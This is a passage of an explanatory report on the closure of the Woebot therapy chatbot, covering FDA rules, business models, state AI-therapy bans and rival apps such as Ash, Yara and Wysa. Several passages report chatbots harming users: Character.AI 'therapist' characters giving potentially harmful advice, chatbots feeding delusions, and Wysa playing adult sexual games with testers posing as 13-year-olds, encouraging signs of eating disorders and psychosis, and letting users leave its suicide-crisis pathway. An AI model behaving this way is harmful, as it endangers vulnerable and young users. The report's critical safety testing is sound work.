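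These are sensible ideas, but a company could not yet design a trial around them. The FDA warns on its web page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper does not convey even proposed expectations about evidence. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper also leaves open which software counts as a device and how much testing each level of risk requires. It adds that formal policy could be months or years away, since the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and took years to follow it with key guidance. The FDA had received hundreds of comments by November, when Reuter covered the responses in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026).

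FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* includes guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental-health treatments, which may offer more specific help. In September 2026, the last month of that fiscal year, the agency still listed the guidance as under construction.

GAO found that, as of November 2026, the FDA had not authorized any chatbot for mental health care. The FDA may have cleared an LLM for another use, though. According to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, UpDoc, a diabetes app cleared in December 2025, uses an LLM to talk to patients and a fixed algorithm to calculate insulin doses. But nine months after that clearance, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorized no generative AI device. Perhaps the agency doesn't count UpDoc as one because the LLM doesn't determine the dose.

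### Whether the FDA had a framework

The FDA had some framework for generative products in mid-2025. Device law already covered them, and the FDA stated that its usual approach to software applied. Woebot Health could have asked the agency for feedback on a planned trial and then filed a De Novo request. It had already corresponded with the agency and received a Breakthrough designation for WB001.

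The narrower complaint that there was no guidance was accurate. FDA feedback to one company is private and generally not binding, and no earlier generative therapy product had succeeded, so Woebot Health had no example to copy. Levy Friedman said of device companies in 2026, "No one really wants to be the guinea pig." The missing guidance also made the first problem, cost, worse, because Woebot Health would have had to guess what the FDA would accept, pay for a trial based on that guess, and perhaps pay again if the guess was wrong.

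The lack of settled FDA rules was an obstacle only for a company that wanted to claim its chatbot treated an illness. Woebot Health could probably have released a generative version as a wellness product, as other developers have. That would have been risky too, because the wellness policy covers only low-risk products and a chatbot for distressed people may not stay low-risk for long. It also would not have helped the company bill insurers.

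By December 2026 the complaint was weaker but still largely true. The FDA had described how it might evaluate generative devices but had not committed to any of those methods. Its TEMPO pilot let a few companies offer treatment under supervision before seeking authorization. Woebot Health, an American company with a certified quality system and years of trial data, looks like a plausible candidate, but the FDA began taking applications six months after Woebot closed.

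## What others concluded, and what happened next

Most later commentary on Woebot's closure draws on Darcy's interview with STAT, since neither the company nor its investors are known to have published a fuller account. Writers still explain the closure in quite different ways. Several similar products have since closed or left a market, which gives some evidence for judging those explanations.

### Careful companies and unreviewed rivals

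The explanation closest to Darcy's is that regulation held back a careful company while general chatbots escaped review. *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being* attributes the closure partly to the FDA, which had not worked out how to regulate a system like Woebot, and partly to LLM tools whose makers never sought FDA approval. The researchers interviewed 24 experts, but their passage on Woebot draws on published accounts, so it does not independently confirm Darcy's story. It also describes Woebot as a simple rule-based system, and the FDA already had a category for scripted therapy software, so the complaint about the FDA applies better to the generative version Woebot Health tested than to the app it closed.

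The imbalance is real. If general chatbots are risky for distressed people, that is a good reason to review them too, but it doesn't show that a therapy chatbot needs less testing.

### Scripts and the generative pivot

Others think Woebot was out of date. Golden and Aboujaoude (2026) say in *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* that the closure illustrates "rather dramatically" the shift from scripted to generative chatbots. They attribute it to regulatory uncertainty and a broader preference for more adaptive systems. Their only citation for this is the STAT article, and they give no figures on Woebot's users or customers.

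Researchers and investors had shifted toward chatbots built on large language models (LLMs). These made up a negligible share of new mental-health chatbot studies before 2023 and 45% in 2024, according to a review cited by Flathers, Cipriani and Torous (2026), in *Cloze*. Slingshot AI, whose therapy chatbot Ash runs on an LLM, raised $93 million in July 2025, the month after Woebot closed, according to Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (2025). Woebot Health's last known investment was in 2022.

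It is less clear that users were better off with generative chatbots. In Woebot Health's own trial, people liked the two versions about equally. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* reports that half of the studies of rule-based chatbots tested whether they worked clinically, compared with 16% of the LLM studies. *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026), from Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that assesses technology for young people, cites what it calls the strongest head-to-head comparison available. In that comparison, users of ELIZA, a scripted chatbot from the 1960s, improved more than users of a modern mental-health chatbot. Generative chatbots may therefore have attracted more money and attention than Woebot without being better at treating people.

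### The missing customer

The commercial explanation is that too few people or institutions would pay for Woebot, whatever the FDA did. Aguilar hinted at this by writing that the story underscored "the business challenge of bringing new modalities to market". Nobody with access to the company's accounts is known to have argued this in full.

But unlike most of the commentary, this explanation is supported by Woebot Health's own history. The company had come to depend on institutions to pay for the app, and it abandoned the WB001 trial when it could have afforded to continue it.

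The main objection is that the FDA and the lack of revenue are hard to separate as reasons for the closure, because authorization could have led insurers to pay for Woebot. But the experience of Pear and Akili suggests that easier FDA authorization would not have been enough to keep it open.

The company's sales and remaining cash would help settle the matter, but neither is public. It still had some money after the closure, since it went on developing a new product.

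### Doubts about chatbot therapy

Refractor offered a different explanation before Darcy gave any reasons. It said that unnamed industry experts thought the closure was most likely a response to the difficulty of delivering effective mental-health services and handling safety online, but it conceded that the reason was unclear. As evidence, it cited a 2023 paper on the ethics of mental-health chatbots in general.

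Better evidence supports doubts about how much such chatbots help. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* cites a meta-analysis of 18 randomized trials with 3,477 participants. Chatbots reduced depression by about a quarter of a standard deviation and anxiety by about a fifth, and the benefit peaked at around eight weeks. Three months later there was no substantial effect on either. Woebot Health's postpartum study, with an even smaller effect on depression, is consistent with this.

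A cheap app can be worth using even if its benefit is small and temporary, especially for someone on a waiting list, but it is harder to sell to an insurer. Weak results could therefore have contributed to the closure by making a pivotal trial look like a bad investment, though Darcy is not known to have said so. There is no public sign that a safety incident prompted the decision.

Flathers and colleagues draw a more limited conclusion, citing Woebot's withdrawal as a sign that commercial mental-health chatbots are neither stable nor necessarily safer. The withdrawal supports the point about stability but isn't evidence about safety.

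### Yara AI

Joe Braidwood, a co-founder of Yara AI, did give safety as the reason for closing. Braidwood, a technology executive, had started the company in 2024 with Richard Stott, a clinical psychologist. They shut down its free LLM chatbot in November 2025 and cancelled a planned subscription. Braidwood wrote on LinkedIn that AI could be wonderful for everyday stress but became dangerous when someone in crisis reached out.

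In an interview reported in *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* (Lazzaro, 2025), Braidwood said that nothing alarming had happened on Yara itself. He was worried by events elsewhere, including the suicide of a 16-year-old ChatGPT user and reports of chatbots feeding delusions. OpenAI's statement that more than a million people a week expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT finally led him to shut Yara down.

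Yara tried to handle the problem with two modes, one offering emotional support and the other steering users towards human help, but it was difficult to tell when to switch. Braidwood said the architecture behind LLMs is poor at detecting small signs that build up over time, and that people who are struggling do not always know how unwell they are.

Yara also ran out of money in July. It had less than $1 million in funding and users in the "low thousands". A venture capital firm was interested, but Braidwood was reluctant to pitch to it with these concerns. In August, a new Illinois law on AI therapy made fundraising even harder, because investors would want proof that the company would not face legal liability.

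Braidwood's account is plausible, though a founder whose company has run out of money has some reason to emphasize principle. He does not cite the cost of FDA authorization as a reason for closing. An AI therapy company could evidently fail without ever paying for a pivotal trial, but Yara was so much smaller than Woebot Health that the comparison is of limited use.

### What Illinois and other states forbid

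Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* took effect on August 1, 2025. Woebot Health had announced its closure in April, so the law is an unlikely cause. The act bars anyone from providing or advertising therapy to the public in the state, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. According to the law firm HeplerBroom, the act applies to any provider serving Illinois residents, wherever it is based.

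Licensed therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping notes, but need the client's written consent before using it on recorded or transcribed sessions. They may not let AI:

- make therapeutic decisions independently
- communicate therapeutically with clients
- recommend treatment without the therapist's review and approval
- detect emotions or mental states

The law defines therapy as services "to diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioral health. The word "improve" could cover apps whose makers avoid FDA review by promising only wellness. However, the law exempts self-help materials that are available to the public and do not purport to offer therapy, and it doesn't specify whether a chatbot can count as self-help material.

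Woebot might have had legal trouble in Illinois if it had stayed open. By 2025 new users needed an access code, so the company would have struggled to argue that the app was available to the public. Clinicians recommended it to patients, and its software classified users' moods. If a rule-based chatbot counts as AI under Illinois law, a clinic offering Woebot might have broken two of the rules for licensed professionals. A freely downloadable self-help app would probably have been in a stronger position.

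State laws still varied widely in late 2026. Golden and Aboujaoude list Nevada as another state that prohibits AI from delivering therapy, with Rhode Island and Maine following in 2026. Utah allows mental-health chatbots but requires disclosure and privacy safeguards. California and New York require companies to detect users in crisis and refer them to help. Many of the state laws do not cover general chatbots that people use for support if the makers do not market them for that purpose.

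A company can sometimes respond by changing its wording. *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda* (Shastri, 2025) reports that in September 2025 Earkick changed its description of its panda chatbot from "empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care". Its chief executive, Karin Andrea Stephan, called the Illinois law "very muddy" and kept the app available in the state.

### The dispute over the bans

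Supporters of the bans argue that therapy needs more than plausible conversation. Mario Treto Jr., who heads the Illinois department that enforces the law, told Shastri that therapy requires empathy, clinical judgment and ethical responsibility, and that AI cannot truly replicate them. Licensing also gives patients some recourse. A therapist who misses a suicidal crisis can face a malpractice suit or lose their license, while Common Sense Media found that the makers of mental-health apps faced no comparable consequences.

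There is evidence of the harm they want to prevent. The consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America tested five "therapist" characters on the platform Character.AI. Several encouraged negative attitudes towards medical professionals and gave potentially harmful advice, according to the federation's *New Report Highlights Mental Health, Privacy Risks of AI Therapy Chatbots* (2026). Golden and Aboujaoude also cite a 2025 study in which widely used LLMs responded inappropriately to about one in five clinically sensitive prompts, while licensed therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time. Larger and more recent models showed no consistent improvement in that study, though newer ones may do better.

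Supporters also reject the idea that a shortage of therapists justifies offering people a chatbot. Kyle Hillman, who lobbied for the Illinois and Nevada bills through the National Association of Social Workers, accepted that not everyone who feels sad needs a therapist, but said that offering a bot to people with serious problems or suicidal thoughts was "such a privileged position". Social workers have a stake in the outcome. Illinois said the law would protect the jobs of behavioral health providers as well as patients, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025).

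Developers object that a ban leaves a careful company no way to show that its app is safe and effective. Nicholas Jacobson, whose lab developed Therabot, told Shastri that Illinois had no clear pathway for doing so, and that the existing system was already failing people. Ash blocked users in Illinois and urged them to email their legislators. According to its message, "misguided legislation" had banned apps like Ash while leaving unregulated chatbots free to cause harm.

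Jacobson's objection is the stronger of the two. Illinois could license chatbots that pass a suitable trial, but it has not offered that option. The state could close the gap in the law that Ash's developer complained about by regulating general chatbots more strictly, without letting Ash back in.

### Ash leaves Britain

Slingshot AI withdrew its Ash app from the United Kingdom in January 2026. Aguilar (2026) reported in *FDA clears AI to detect 14 conditions from CT. What's next?* that the company told users the app might conflict with regulations. Aguilar added that Britain gives companies little room to avoid medical-device rules by calling a product a wellness tool. No regulator is known to have ordered the withdrawal, and the company describes it as voluntary.

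In slides that the FDA published, Slingshot AI had presented Ash as a "consumer wellbeing app" for daily struggles. It has also described Ash as an AI "specifically designed to support mental health". A British regulator could reasonably ask which description applied.

*Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)* (Stamatis, Kruzan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of what users did after the withdrawal. In February and March 2026, Slingshot AI emailed 7,415 randomly chosen British adults who had used Ash in the 90 days before the withdrawal. Only 393 (5.3%) responded.

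| Main source of support after losing Ash | Share of 384 respondents |
|---|---|
| General AI tools such as ChatGPT | 27% |
| No support sought | 26% |
| Friends, family or partner | 16% |
| Private therapist or counselor | 8% |
| Other mental health or well-being apps | 5% |
| National Health Service (NHS) | 5% |

About 60% said their access to support had got worse. People who turned to general AI mostly chose it because it was instant (78%) and cheap (74%), and only 18% said it felt more helpful than the alternatives. In written comments, 62 people judged general AI inferior to Ash and 43 found it adequate or comparable. Eight had kept using Ash from Britain through a virtual private network.

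These results support the developers' warning that removing a therapy chatbot does not send most of its users to a therapist. But respondents had used Ash more than non-respondents, with a median of 10 sessions compared with 2. The invitation also said the results would inform policy work, which gave people who wanted Ash back a reason to reply.

The survey had no question about what people had used before Ash disappeared, so some of those relying on ChatGPT may have already been doing so. It also did not measure how ill anyone was, so some of the people who sought no support may not have needed any.

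Slingshot AI had a financial interest in the findings. One of its employees led the analysis, and only one of the five authors was an academic unaffiliated with the company. Stamatis and colleagues disclose these ties and report criticisms of Ash, including a complaint that it kept asking questions without reaching a resolution.

The survey also cannot show that Ash was safer or more effective than ChatGPT. The company's earlier trials of Ash had no control groups. It released another study in November 2025 to a cool reception, which Aguilar (2025) reported under the headline *Therapy chatbot study lands with a thud*.

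### Wysa, which kept going

Wysa, a company with a similar product, stayed in business. Its chatbot also teaches CBT techniques and was originally rule-based, but the company has since added generative AI within a fixed structure. By 2026, Wysa reported more than 6 million users in 105 countries.

Wysa has more ways to earn money than Woebot Health had. Individuals can use the basic app for free or pay for an annual subscription. Schools and counseling services buy a separate product for young people, according to *Mental Health Apps for Students Are Growing* (Prothero, 2026). Much of the company's recent growth has come from selling tools to NHS talking-therapy services, according to the communications agency Bridgehead Communications.

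Like Woebot Health, Wysa has an FDA Breakthrough Device designation but no FDA authorization for a mental-health chatbot. Wysa's designation is for a product for people with chronic pain and depression or anxiety. Wysa is still operating, which somewhat supports the commercial explanation of Woebot's closure but doesn't show that Wysa is profitable.

It also doesn't show that the app is safe. In May 2026, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford's Brainstorm Lab rated Wysa's consumer app an "Unacceptable" risk for teenagers. Testers posing as 13-year-olds got the chatbot to play adult sexual games. It responded enthusiastically to signs of eating disorders, mania and psychosis, and let users leave its suicide-crisis pathway after a single denial.

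Wysa's chief executive, Jo Aggarwal, told Prothero that the testers had used a self-help tool for adults, not the company's youth product. Aggarwal said Wysa had fixed a problem with retrieving safety plans but strongly rejected any description of the app as unsafe. The claim that the app is for adults is weak, because Wysa's own terms allow users from age 13 and the app does not ask their age at sign-up.

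The assessment also has limits. It used a single test account for Wysa and did not measure what happened to real teenagers. Common Sense Media also takes funding from industry, including some makers of the technology it evaluates, though it says its funders have no influence over its findings.

Two other consumer apps in the assessment, Earkick and Youper, disappeared from app stores in April 2026 without notice or public explanation. Together they had reported more than 3 million users. Woebot Health, by contrast, had given its users nine weeks to download their conversations.

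The assessment rated two school services, Alongside and Sonar, much safer than Wysa. On Sonar, students text with trained human coaches, who get suggestions from AI. Alongside uses a chatbot but alerts school staff when a conversation looks dangerous. When testers simulated crises on the two services, a person called the student's guardian within 15 minutes. But Alongside labeled at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts as no risk, so a counselor relying on its alerts could have missed it.

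Woebot also reached patients through institutions, but it lacked this kind of human backup.
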